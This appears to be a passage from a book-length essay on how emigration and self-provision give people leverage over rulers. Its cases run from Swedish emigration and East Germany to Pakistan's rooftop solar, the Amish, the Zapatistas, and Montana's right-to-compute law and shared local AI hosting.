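Hirschman's statistical evidence comes from John MacDonald's study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War. In places with more emigration, fewer people voted socialist. This is what we would expect if emigration relieved pressure on rulers, but the comparison can't show that emigration caused the difference.

MacDonald himself attributed much of this pattern to how people held land. Families that owned or rented small scattered plots each tried to improve their own position, and many sent members abroad. On big farms, large numbers of wage laborers shared an employer and were more likely to organize against him. Smallholders might therefore have been less militant even if nobody had emigrated, which gives some reason to doubt that a country of self-providing households would stand up to its rulers together.

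Hirschman also noticed that many of the countries that lost the most people to emigration extended the vote during the same years. He suggested that governments could more safely let others take part once some of the most discontented people had left. If so, emigration relieved the rulers, but the people who stayed still gained political rights.

#### Sweden

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, equal to a quarter of the average population. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) found that the places the emigrants left became more politically active. Harsh employers might both drive people away and prevent unions from forming, so Karadja and Prawitz looked for emigration that had started for a reason unrelated to local politics, rather than simply comparing places with high and low emigration.

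1. Between 1864 and 1867, unusual frosts during the growing season ruined harvests in many parts of Sweden.
2. Nearly all emigrants left through Gothenburg or Malmö. Leaving was cheaper for people who lived near these ports, so a frost there led to more emigration than a similar frost farther away.
3. The first emigrants wrote home and sent prepaid tickets to relatives, so the places that lost many people in the 1860s kept losing them for decades.
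4. The study used the combination of frost and closeness to a port to predict emigration from about 2,400 municipalities. It allowed separately for the direct effects of frost and of distance, since a hungry district or one near a port might differ politically for other reasons.

In an earlier version of the study, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) report these effects.

| Outcome | If emigration was higher by | Estimated effect |
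|---|---|---|
| Membership in unions and the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | 100 percent | 2.3 percentage points higher |
| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 10 percent | 0.32 points higher |
| Vote for left-wing parties, 1911–1921 | 10 percent | 1.2 points higher |
| Turnout in the same elections | 10 percent | 0.8 points higher |
| Local welfare spending per person, 1919 | 100 percent | 1.1 kronor higher, or 40 percent of the average |
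| Small municipalities choosing an elected council over open town meetings, 1919 | 100 percent | 4.7 points more likely |

The first effect would move an average municipality to about the top tenth for membership. Welfare spending was also higher in 1918, when the richest local voters could still cast up to 40 votes each. This suggests that wealthy people made concessions before they lost formal control, though Karadja and Prawitz accept that other causes may have contributed.

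Karadja and Prawitz's preferred explanation is that emigration insured people against the risks of protest. Employers could dismiss, evict and blacklist union members, but a worker with a brother in Minnesota had somewhere to go. In the company town of Ljusne, the main employer owned every building and banned political organizing. After it clashed with the local Social Democrats in 1906, more than a hundred workers emigrated, and newspapers across the country reported it. When the plant closed the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers. The economist Robert Margo, whom they cite, found that the threat of Black families leaving similarly limited how far local governments in the American South could discriminate against them.

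Swedish employers and officials thought they needed the people who were leaving. Landowners complained of a shortage of workers, and others worried about finding enough recruits for the army. A public commission published 21 volumes on the problem in 1913 and recommended better conditions for ordinary people rather than a ban on leaving. One earlier proposal was to help the landless buy small farms. In a parliamentary debate in 1904, the minister of agriculture discussed whether the plots should be large enough to live on, or small enough that their owners "would invariably need to seek employment with others". Landowners wanted the plots small, so that people would stay in Sweden but still have to work for them.

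The statistical result is in dispute. In a comment with nearly the same title, *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2020) objects that the data omit about 30 percent of Swedish emigrants. In a later version, Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) adds that the study ignores migration within Sweden and that frost and distance predict emigration too weakly to support its conclusions. He says that correcting any one of these problems eliminates the relationship between emigration and politics. In *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom* (2020), Karadja and Prawitz reply that they found no bias from the missing emigrants in their own tests, and that his extra controls remove most of the differences they need for the comparison.

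The estimates may be less precise than they appear because the frost data come from only 32 weather stations. Many of the 2,400 municipalities share the same readings, so they provide much less independent evidence than 2,400 separate readings would. The history of Ljusne and the commission doesn't depend on these statistics, and it shows that emigration worried the powerful and protected some activists, even if its average effect on Swedish politics remains uncertain. The effect may differ elsewhere. Karadja and Prawitz mention a study of Italy after the 2008 financial crisis in which emigration hampered political change.

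#### East Germany in the 1980s

East Germany's government used emigration as a safety valve. In late 1983 it let anyone with family abroad apply to leave. It did so because it was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany had attached conditions to two loans of a billion marks each. The Soviet Union, which wanted an arms agreement with the West, was also pressing it. The would-be emigrants gained from this, but the lenders and the Soviet Union had the leverage over the government.

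Applicants risked losing their jobs, so applying showed determination. The government could therefore identify its more stubborn opponents and let them go. An additional 65,200 people left in two years. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* compares crime in counties that lost more people in 1984 with crime in counties that lost fewer. In the following year, attempts to cross the border illegally fell by about 15 percent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, and other political crimes fell by about 13 percent. Letting people leave seems to have relieved pressure on the government.

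From 1987 emigration had the opposite effect. Over the whole period after the reform, illegal border crossings and attempts rose by more than 200 percent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, and petitions about exit visas rose by about 51 percent. Emigrants gave the people they left behind a contact in the West and an example of how to get out. An internal government report estimated that every permitted departure produced one or two new applicants. But these people wanted to leave East Germany, which is different from wanting to change how it was governed.

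In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. At home, some demonstrators shouted "We want out", while others answered "We're staying here" and called for reform. In Leipzig people marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, and more than 300,000 turned out on November 6. The Berlin Wall opened three days later. In his 1993 essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman concluded that exit and voice, which he had earlier treated mainly as alternatives, had combined to bring down the regime.

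The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German counties in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003). Counties with more emigration generally had more protest, up to a point beyond which protest declined. In his 2006 book *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff argues that the mass departures gave protesters something to rally around. He also argues, according to Holy-Disorder's blog post on the book, *The 'voice' of protest and the 'exit' of emigration* (2009), that very heavy emigration removed the activists who would have led the protests.

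This helps explain why emigration sometimes relieves pressure on rulers and sometimes adds to it. Some departures show people that their neighbors are as unhappy as they are, but too many leave those who stay with too few people to organize with. East Germany also had a rival state next door that automatically accepted its citizens, and by 1989 Moscow was no longer willing to send tanks. Emigration could hardly have had the same effect without those conditions.

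### How self-providers differ from emigrants

Unlike emigrants, self-providers remain in their ruler's territory. Once a worker from Ljusne had reached Minnesota, no Swedish employer could evict him and the Swedish state could not tax his farm. A family that grows its own food in Ljusne can still lose its house or land.

Staying also lets self-providers vote, march and sue, whereas emigrants usually give up any say in the politics of the country they leave. Self-providers can encourage others to follow them, as Swedish emigrants did with letters and prepaid tickets. A family that has learned to run a small power system can teach its neighbors and give them copies of its AI model for free. If the insurance explanation for Sweden is right, self-provision might also make people bolder, because a worker with a full pantry has less to fear from dismissal. But that insurance would have failed in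 Ljusne, where the employer owned the houses.

The two kinds of departure also affect the economy differently. Emigration from Sweden appears to have raised wages by making workers scarce. People who give up jobs to provide for themselves would also make workers scarcer, but they would still occupy land that others want. Governors could count the people who left Sweden, but rulers may not notice a family that grows more vegetables and works fewer hours. Self-provision becomes visible when many households stop buying the same thing at the same time, as they have with electricity in Pakistan.

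### Pakistan's rooftop solar boom

Pakistan's electricity was expensive and unreliable when Chinese solar panels became very cheap. According to the energy think tank Ember, the country imported 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, about twice as much as the year before. That equaled more than a third of the capacity of the power plants on its grid, although panels produce less per gigawatt because they work only in daylight. Households, farms and factories installed them largely without government support.

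The electricity generated for the national grid fell by more than a tenth between the financial years 2021–22 and 2023–24, partly because of an economic crisis and higher prices. The fall was costly because the government had promised to pay many power plants for being available, whether or not anyone used their electricity. These payments came to roughly two trillion rupees (about $7 billion) in 2024–25, and customers cover them through their bills.

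When some customers leave, the others pay more. Suppose ten households share fixed costs of 100,000 rupees a month, or 10,000 each. If three stop buying electricity, the remaining seven pay about 14,300 each, although they use no more than before. Their higher bills then give the next household a reason to buy panels. In March 2025 the government estimated that customers who sold solar power to the grid had shifted 159 billion rupees of costs onto other customers. The government had an interest in blaming them, since its own contracts with the power plants had created most of the fixed costs. But it also said that these solar customers were concentrated in nine large cities and that many were in affluent areas. Tenants and poorer families were among those who had to pay more.

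#### How the government responded

The loss of customers put some pressure on the government to offer cheaper electricity. It ended its contracts with five private power producers in October 2024 and renegotiated others, and in April 2025 it cut household prices by about 7 rupees per kilowatt-hour. Nobody can say how much of this was due to solar panels, because fuel had also become cheaper and protesters had used voice, occupying part of Rawalpindi for two weeks in the summer of 2024 over electricity bills. Unlike Nigeria's treasury, Pakistan's could not simply cover the losses, because an International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan program limited its spending.

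The government also made solar less attractive. In 2025 it put a 10 percent sales tax on imported panels, after proposing 18 percent. It also wanted to change net metering, which let households largely offset the electricity they bought with the electricity they sent to the grid. In March 2025 a cabinet committee approved cutting the price for surplus solar power from 27 rupees a unit to 10 for new customers, but the full cabinet sent the plan back for more consultation.

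In February 2026 the electricity regulator replaced net metering with net billing, under which households sell power at a low wholesale rate and buy it at the full retail price. Suppose that over a month a home sends 350 units to the grid during the day and takes 350 back at night. Under net metering the two would roughly cancel out. Under net billing, if the home sells at 10 rupees and buys at 40, it earns 3,500 rupees and is charged 14,000, so it owes 10,500. When existing solar owners protested that the new rules would break their contracts, the prime minister ordered a review to protect them.

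These owners kept some political influence because they were still connected to the grid, sold it power and had money at stake in its rules. But they used that influence mainly to defend the payments they received. Households without panels gained nothing from the dispute, and their bills might have risen if the owners won.

The new rules also don't affect most of the panels. At the end of 2024 only about 4 gigawatts of solar capacity was under net metering, a small part of what Pakistan had imported. The other owners mostly use their own power and have none to sell. If selling pays badly, more owners will buy batteries and depend on the grid even less. The government could then tax batteries or charge every connected household a fixed monthly fee. A family could avoid the fee by disconnecting, but it would have to store enough power for cloudy weeks.

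Pakistan's solar owners have gained a lot of protection against high prices and power cuts, but their political leverage is more limited. They put pressure on a government that needed their payments, which then passed some of the loss on to people who couldn't leave the grid. Losses could shift in a similar way if many well-off households used local AI, solar panels and private wells to stop paying for public services.

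### What AI could supply in each case

In most of these cases, people had leverage because a ruler needed something only they could provide. The table shows how far AI and capable robots might provide it instead.

| Case | What the ruler needed | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kings and merchants | Tax revenue from trade and finance | Partly, through taxes on AI companies, which might threaten to leave too |
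| Ireland, 1950s | Workers, taxpayers and a lasting population | Work and revenue, but not a nation |
| East Germany before 1961 | Young, skilled workers | Most of their work |
| East Germany, 1989 | Workers, loyal police and Soviet support | Work, surveillance and policing, but not an ally |
| Vietnam | Careful work in the rice fields | Yes, with good enough field robots |
| Sweden | Farm and factory workers, and soldiers | Most of their work, with capable robots |
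| Italy before 1914 | Few of the people who left | It had little need to |
| Pakistan | Customers to pay for its power plants | Data centers could buy the electricity |

Pakistan has already tried the last of these. In May 2025 the government set aside 2,000 megawatts for Bitcoin mining and AI data centers, partly to find buyers for unused electricity. The IMF objected to selling them the power cheaply. If such customers paid enough to cover the plants' fixed costs, the government would have less reason to mind when households left the grid. Households still on the grid might pay less, because the data centers would share the costs.

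In Vietnam, robots would have removed almost all of the farmers' leverage. The government gave up collective farming because it couldn't make people plant carefully. With robots to do the planting, it could have left the families to their small plots or taken those as well. Swedish farms had already moved a little in this direction. Karadja and Prawitz find that emigration led farmers to use less labor and more capital. But farmers couldn't replace all the workers who left, which is why the commission was still worrying about emigration in 1913.

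The owners of movable wealth are the exception. If more of a country's income goes to the owners of AI systems, its government will depend on them more than it did on merchants, at least until it has AI of its own. They can move money and model files abroad very quickly, though not data centers. The restraint that Montesquieu thought movable wealth placed on kings could therefore survive, but it would mostly protect the owners of AI companies rather than smallholders, whose wealth is still in their land.

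For everyone else, AI would make other countries more like Italy before 1914, where the government could let people leave without much concern. If the Irish government of the 1950s had lived on taxes from data centers, it might have welcomed emigration, since each family that left would have been one fewer to house and support. Only the voters who remained could have made it treat emigration as a problem.

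## What keeps a self-providing community's independence in place

Voters can protect people whom a government could easily do without, even if those people seldom vote. The Amish, a Protestant group, are probably the best-known people in a rich country who largely provide for themselves. They traditionally farm with horses, avoid grid electricity and look after their own sick and old. They have kept much of this way of life, but they needed a good deal of help from outsiders.

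### The Amish and Social Security

In 1955 the US government extended Social Security, its pension and disability program, to self-employed farmers. The Amish pay income, sales, property and school taxes (Elizabethtown College, *Government*). But they saw Social Security as insurance, which they considered a failure to trust God, and they believed that family and church should care for the old. *Pay Unto Caesar* (Igou, 1999) quotes an Amishman who feared that depending on outsiders would "inevitably lead to the breakup of our order".

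In the fall of 1956, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials met Amish farmers in Ohio, and most farmers in the area then paid. Some refused to hand over money but left enough in the bank for the IRS to take. A stricter group closed their accounts. The IRS asked dairy co-operatives to turn over these farmers' milk payments, but most co-operatives refused, so the IRS began to take animals. According to TIME's *Ohio Unto Caesar*, agents seized 28 head of livestock from 15 farmers in two counties. County records showed no request for public assistance from any Amish person.

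Closing a bank account made a farmer's money harder to seize, but it left the IRS with only the things he needed for farming to take. Valentine Byler of New Wilmington, Pennsylvania, owed $308.96 in tax for four years. On April 18, 1961, agents took three of his six horses while he was working them in the field before spring plowing. The IRS sold the horses for $460, kept the tax and $113.15 for the costs of the sale, and returned $37.89. Byler finished his plowing with horses borrowed from a neighbor, so the Amish habit of helping one another saved his planting but had not prevented the seizure.

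The seizure made Byler famous. The *New York Herald Tribune* ran an editorial headlined "Welfarism Gone Mad", and an IRS spokesman admitted that newspapers in some Communist countries had picked up the story. More than forty strangers wrote to Byler, and some sent money. An earlier Amish petition with 14,000 signatures had achieved nothing, but in September 1961 Amish bishops met the head of the IRS in Washington, with senators present, and the IRS agreed to stop seizing property while the dispute continued. The Amish hired a lawyer but dropped their lawsuit because going to court troubled their consciences. They asked Congress for an exemption instead, and in 1965 Congress put one into the bill that created Medicare.

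Their self-sufficiency made the seizures look absurd, since the government was taking a farmer's horses to enroll him in a program he would never use. It also made the exemption cheap for the government. The new law canceled nearly $250,000 owed by some 15,000 people, according to Igou, or about $17 each. Anyone who takes the exemption also gives up the benefits, so the government makes up part of the lost taxes by paying less in pensions.

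According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), the law also requires applicants to belong to a recognized religious sect and follow its teachings. The sect must have existed since the end of 1950 and have a long practice of providing reasonably for its dependent members. A village founded in 2026 that runs on solar panels and local AI could not qualify, even if it took good care of its elderly members.

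### Amish schools and Amish employers

Schools caused a similar conflict. In November 1965, officials in Hazleton, Iowa, tried to put Amish children on a bus to the public school because their own school's teacher had no certificate. The children ran into a cornfield, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of them. Amish America's *The 1965 Iowa Amish School Incident* reports that people credit the picture with building national support for the Supreme Court case that followed.

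In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled on grounds of religious freedom that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school after eighth grade. The state required attendance until 16 and had fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children at home. The Amish generally avoid lawsuits, so a committee of outsiders, founded by the Lutheran pastor William Lindholm, organized the defense. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion relied partly on Amish self-sufficiency. Wisconsin had argued that schooling makes people self-reliant, and Burger answered that the Amish trained their children for useful work and rejected public welfare.

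Burger also made clear that self-sufficiency was not enough. He gave the example of Henry David Thoreau, the American writer who lived for two years in a cabin at Walden Pond because he rejected the values of his time. Burger wrote that Thoreau's choice was philosophical and personal, not religious, so the same constitutional protection did not cover it. Most people who want to live apart with AI today would lack that protection for the same reason.

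The U.S. Supreme Court set another limit in *United States v. Lee* (1982). Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, paid no Social Security tax for the Amish workers he employed in his carpentry shop. The Federalist Society reports that the IRS assessed him $27,000. The 1965 exemption covered only the self-employed, and the government's lawyer argued that Congress had kept the exemption narrow so that contributions would not become voluntary. The justices accepted that paying violated Lee's faith but ruled against him unanimously. Burger reasoned that if Lee could refuse this tax, a pacifist could refuse to pay the part of income tax that funds war. He added that people who choose to do business with others cannot impose their own religious limits on the rules that bind everyone in that business.

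The ruling mattered more as farmland became expensive and more Amish took jobs in workshops and construction. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to wages when employer and employee both belong to such a sect. By then the Amish had a permanent national committee for dealing with officials. According to Amish America's *Amish & The Government (7 Common Questions)*, the three-person committee was founded in 1967 over the military draft and has since negotiated about insurance, labor rules and photo IDs.

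The Amish gained exemptions from a tax and from high school through voice, and much of that voice came from other people. In the terms of the extended game, R was low because they had little that the government wanted to take, and public sympathy raised K, the cost of taking it. The Cherokee also fed themselves and won in the Supreme Court, but they held land that Georgia wanted.

### The Zapatistas of Chiapas

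The Zapatistas, most of them Maya farmers in the southern Mexican state of Chiapas, began with an armed uprising on January 1, 1994, when they seized several towns. The army drove them back, but large crowds marched for peace in Mexico City, and the government declared a ceasefire after twelve days. Supporters also took over ranches, and much of their later self-provision depended on that land.

The truce was fragile. In February 1995 President Ernesto Zedillo sent the army into Zapatista territory and ordered the arrest of the leaders. After more protests, Congress passed a law in March that suspended the warrants so talks could go on. In February 1996 the two sides signed the San Andrés Accords, which promised indigenous peoples constitutional rights to govern themselves. Zedillo then rejected the bill a congressional commission had drafted to carry out the accords. In 2001 Congress passed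 a much weaker version, and the Zapatistas broke off contact with the government.

They decided to put the accords into practice themselves. In 2003 they set up five regional centers, where councils of ordinary villagers took turns governing. Their communities run schools that teach in local languages and clinics that combine herbal and modern medicine. The teachers and health workers usually receive no wage, but in many places their neighbors give them food or work their fields. The movement refuses government teachers, subsidies and welfare payments. Its villages still sell coffee abroad, accept donations from foreign supporters and send difficult medical cases to outside hospitals.

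Refusing state aid keeps officials from using it to control people, but it is expensive for poor families. A federal program that began in 2019 pays farmers to plant trees. It offered 5,000 pesos a month at first and required 2.5 hectares of land. Zapatista families have to turn that money down while their neighbors accept it. Some families have left the movement to receive such payments, and programs tied to individual plots have sharpened disputes over who owns the land. A government can therefore weaken a self-providing community without arresting anyone, by offering its members money.

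Outside attention has protected the Zapatistas, although not reliably. The government had little need for their work or taxes, but it needed foreign investors, and many reporters were watching. Investors did not always favor restraint. In January 1995 a consultant to Chase Manhattan bank wrote that the government would need to "eliminate the Zapatistas" to show that it controlled the country. The bank disowned the memo. In December 1997 paramilitaries at Acteal killed 45 people from a pacifist group that sympathized with the Zapatistas. Most of the victims were women and children.

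The Zapatistas' position has since become harder. Criminal gangs have been fighting over smuggling routes in Chiapas, and in November 2023 the Zapatistas replaced their municipalities and regional councils with smaller governments in each community, partly to survive attacks. In April 2025 soldiers and police arrested two Zapatista men on kidnapping charges, then released them within weeks after protests in Mexico and abroad. That fall, the Fray Bartolomé de las Casas human rights center reported that a rival group had burned houses at Belén, a settlement on land the movement had taken over in 1994. The center accused the authorities of complicity. A 2024 constitutional reform gave indigenous communities more legal standing, but in February 2026, thirty years after the San Andrés Accords were signed, Mexico had still not fully carried them out.

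The Amish hold ordinary deeds to their land and have a clear exemption in federal law. The Zapatistas have more complete self-government, with their own courts as well as schools, but much of their land has no title that a Mexican judge would enforce. They depend more on their numbers and on how much trouble the government expects if it moves against them.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators now want to guarantee people's freedom to run their own AI. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first such law. It covers the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", which it defines to include hardware, software and machine learning. State and local officials may restrict these only when necessary to serve a compelling public interest, and no more than that interest requires.

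Suppose a Montana city banned AI models above a certain size from home computers because criminals might use them for hacking. A resident could sue, and the city would have to show why punishing the hackers was not enough. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault give a similar example of a family that needs special approval for a powerful home server. They work for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for right-to-compute laws, and argue that the government should regulate harmful conduct, not computing power itself.

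The act names four interests that can justify a restriction, and courts may accept others.

- Operators of critical infrastructure that AI controls must have a plan for managing the risks.
- Officials can act against fraud and deception.
- They can protect people, especially children, from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes.
- They can prevent nuisances from data-center buildings, such as noise.

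The act also doesn't override federal law, so a family in Montana would have to obey if Congress banned Chinese open-weight models. It restrains only governments, so a chip maker can still refuse to sell and a landlord can still forbid a server in the basement. It protects the computer but not the field, the well or the house. A later legislature could repeal the act by an ordinary vote.

The first disputes have concerned data centers, not home computers. The company Quantica proposed one on 5,000 acres at Broadview, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of county voters to approve any such project. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, quotes the county commission's chair as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do." According to Mountain Journal, one campaigner, a homesteading mother of six named Kassi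 Solberg, went to the meetings and proposed a zoning rule before she turned to a ballot initiative.

In October 2026 the city of Missoula broadened its definition of data centers to stop them from expanding within the city (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). A local company, CubCloud AI, sued on November 4. It argues that the ban is too broad to satisfy the act (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). If judges read the exception for nuisances narrowly, a law that protects a smallholder's home server will also make it harder for her to stop a data center next door, although the data center is a much greater threat to her way of life.

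Few states have followed Montana. Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025 that keeps local governments from restricting computing in a person's home, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that an ordinary bill went to further study instead of becoming law. A committee had approved Ohio's *House Bill 392*, but the full House had not passed it by August 2026. South Carolina's bill was still in committee in March. More bills may follow, because ALEC, a network of mostly conservative legislators and businesses that writes model bills, gives state legislators a ready-made text in its *Right to Compute Act*.

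### Whether an option that others can cancel makes people free

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, disagree about how much freedom the option to leave can give people. Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known modern defender, holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. Republicans call living under such power "domination."

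Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that exit is often the best remedy for it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. One person can dominate another who needs something from them, such as a job or a home, and can't easily get it elsewhere.
2. If the weaker person can get it elsewhere at little cost, the stronger one gains nothing by making unreasonable demands, because the weaker person will leave.
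3. So making exit cheaper reduces domination, and nobody has to supervise the stronger person's behavior.

Workers in a town with one employer have to put up with the boss's moods, but they wouldn't if there were twenty similar employers, even if no law forbade bad moods. Taylor therefore wants governments to help people leave, for example with cash and support for retraining or moving. Mark Warren makes a related case in "Voting with Your Feet" (2011). He thinks democratic theorists have neglected exit, which gives people with little voice a form of power that is easy to use, and which can make the powerful listen to them.

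Exit also has an advantage over voting because a person can leave without persuading a majority. Even if the Amish lost every vote in Congress, they could still leave a bad employer. A household with a local model has the same kind of freedom to leave an AI company.

The republican reply concerns who controls the exit. Suppose a landlord tells his tenants that they may leave whenever they like, but keeps the only key to the gate. Even if the gate has been open for years, a tenant who wants it open next year has to stay on good terms with him. East Germans who applied to leave in 1984 were in this position, since the government that let them go could have stopped granting permission at any time.

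On the republican view, a family that keeps its land only by a ruler's good will is dominated, even if the ruler is so good-natured that the chance of losing the land is close to zero. Because it depends on that good will, the family may avoid joining a protest or quarreling with an official. This domination is separate from the risk of losing the land, which a cautious family could allow for in its plans. For example, if there is a 5 percent chance each year that the ruler will take the land, the family has only a 36 percent chance of keeping it for twenty years.

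Taylor's side can answer that votes and courts are also subject to other people's control. Congress could repeal the Amish exemption, and a majority of voters might approve. Republican theorists accept this, but they distinguish between a ruler who can act on a whim and one who has to act in public, under rules that the people affected can challenge, which makes protection a matter of degree.

| Protection | Who could end it | What that would take |
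|---|---|---|
| Officials not bothering to tax gardens | The officials | A change of mind |
| Montana's act | The state legislature | An ordinary law |
| Amish exemption from Social Security | Congress | An ordinary law |
| Amish children's freedom to leave school early | The Supreme Court | A decision to abandon its own precedent |

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Taylor and Warren recommend an exit that a government secures. Their argument is more convincing when the threat is an employer or an AI company, because the state can protect people's ability to leave. When the state itself is the threat, a household that stays on its territory has no higher authority to protect it. The republican reply is then much stronger, and the household's members need some share in controlling the state.

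A community free of outside rulers can still dominate members who have no money, no land of their own and nowhere else to go. Justice William Douglas partly dissented in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* because the Court had heard from only one of the Amish children about what they wanted. A teenager who left school at 14 may find it hard to leave the Amish later.

### Sharing a model instead of owning one

Hegghammer concludes that people who want private AI should share hardware, because home machines are expensive. If privacy requires owning one, only the rich will have it. He recommends hosts that run large open-weight models for many customers and promise not to store their conversations. He uses one in Europe for his taxes, emails and diary. It is less secure than a home machine that works offline, but he considers it much more private than the big AI companies' own services.

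It is also cheap. The open model he uses most costs about $0.26 per task, against $7.63 for Anthropic's Claude Fable. He warns that companies selling hardware for home use have an interest in promoting the dream of running models locally.

A village could set up its own host. A £35,000 machine shared by a hundred households would cost each of them £350, and it would sit idle far less than a hundred separate machines. But a shared machine gives the authorities one place to go with an order, much as a chief gave the British someone to command in the Burmese hills. Some members would be prudent to keep a small model at home too, for private questions and for when the shared machine is down.

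Sharing a machine also brings back politics, because somebody has to decide who waits when it is busy, whether it keeps records, and what happens to a family that can't pay. Carson sees only two ways to settle such questions. Either the machine's users decide together, or the owner decides and everyone else must "submit or leave". He therefore criticizes plans for privately owned cities and for networks of miniature states run by corporations. He would let people act without asking permission wherever they can, and settle the rest democratically. One of his models is a network of local co-operatives, each governed by its own members.

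With a shared host, exit would also strengthen voice. The host needs its members' fees, and a member can leave without losing much because other hosts can run the same open model. The host is like the dependent ruler in Clark and colleagues' game, who faces people with a credible threat to leave. A member who dislikes the rules on record-keeping can therefore argue against them at the next meeting and expect the others to listen.
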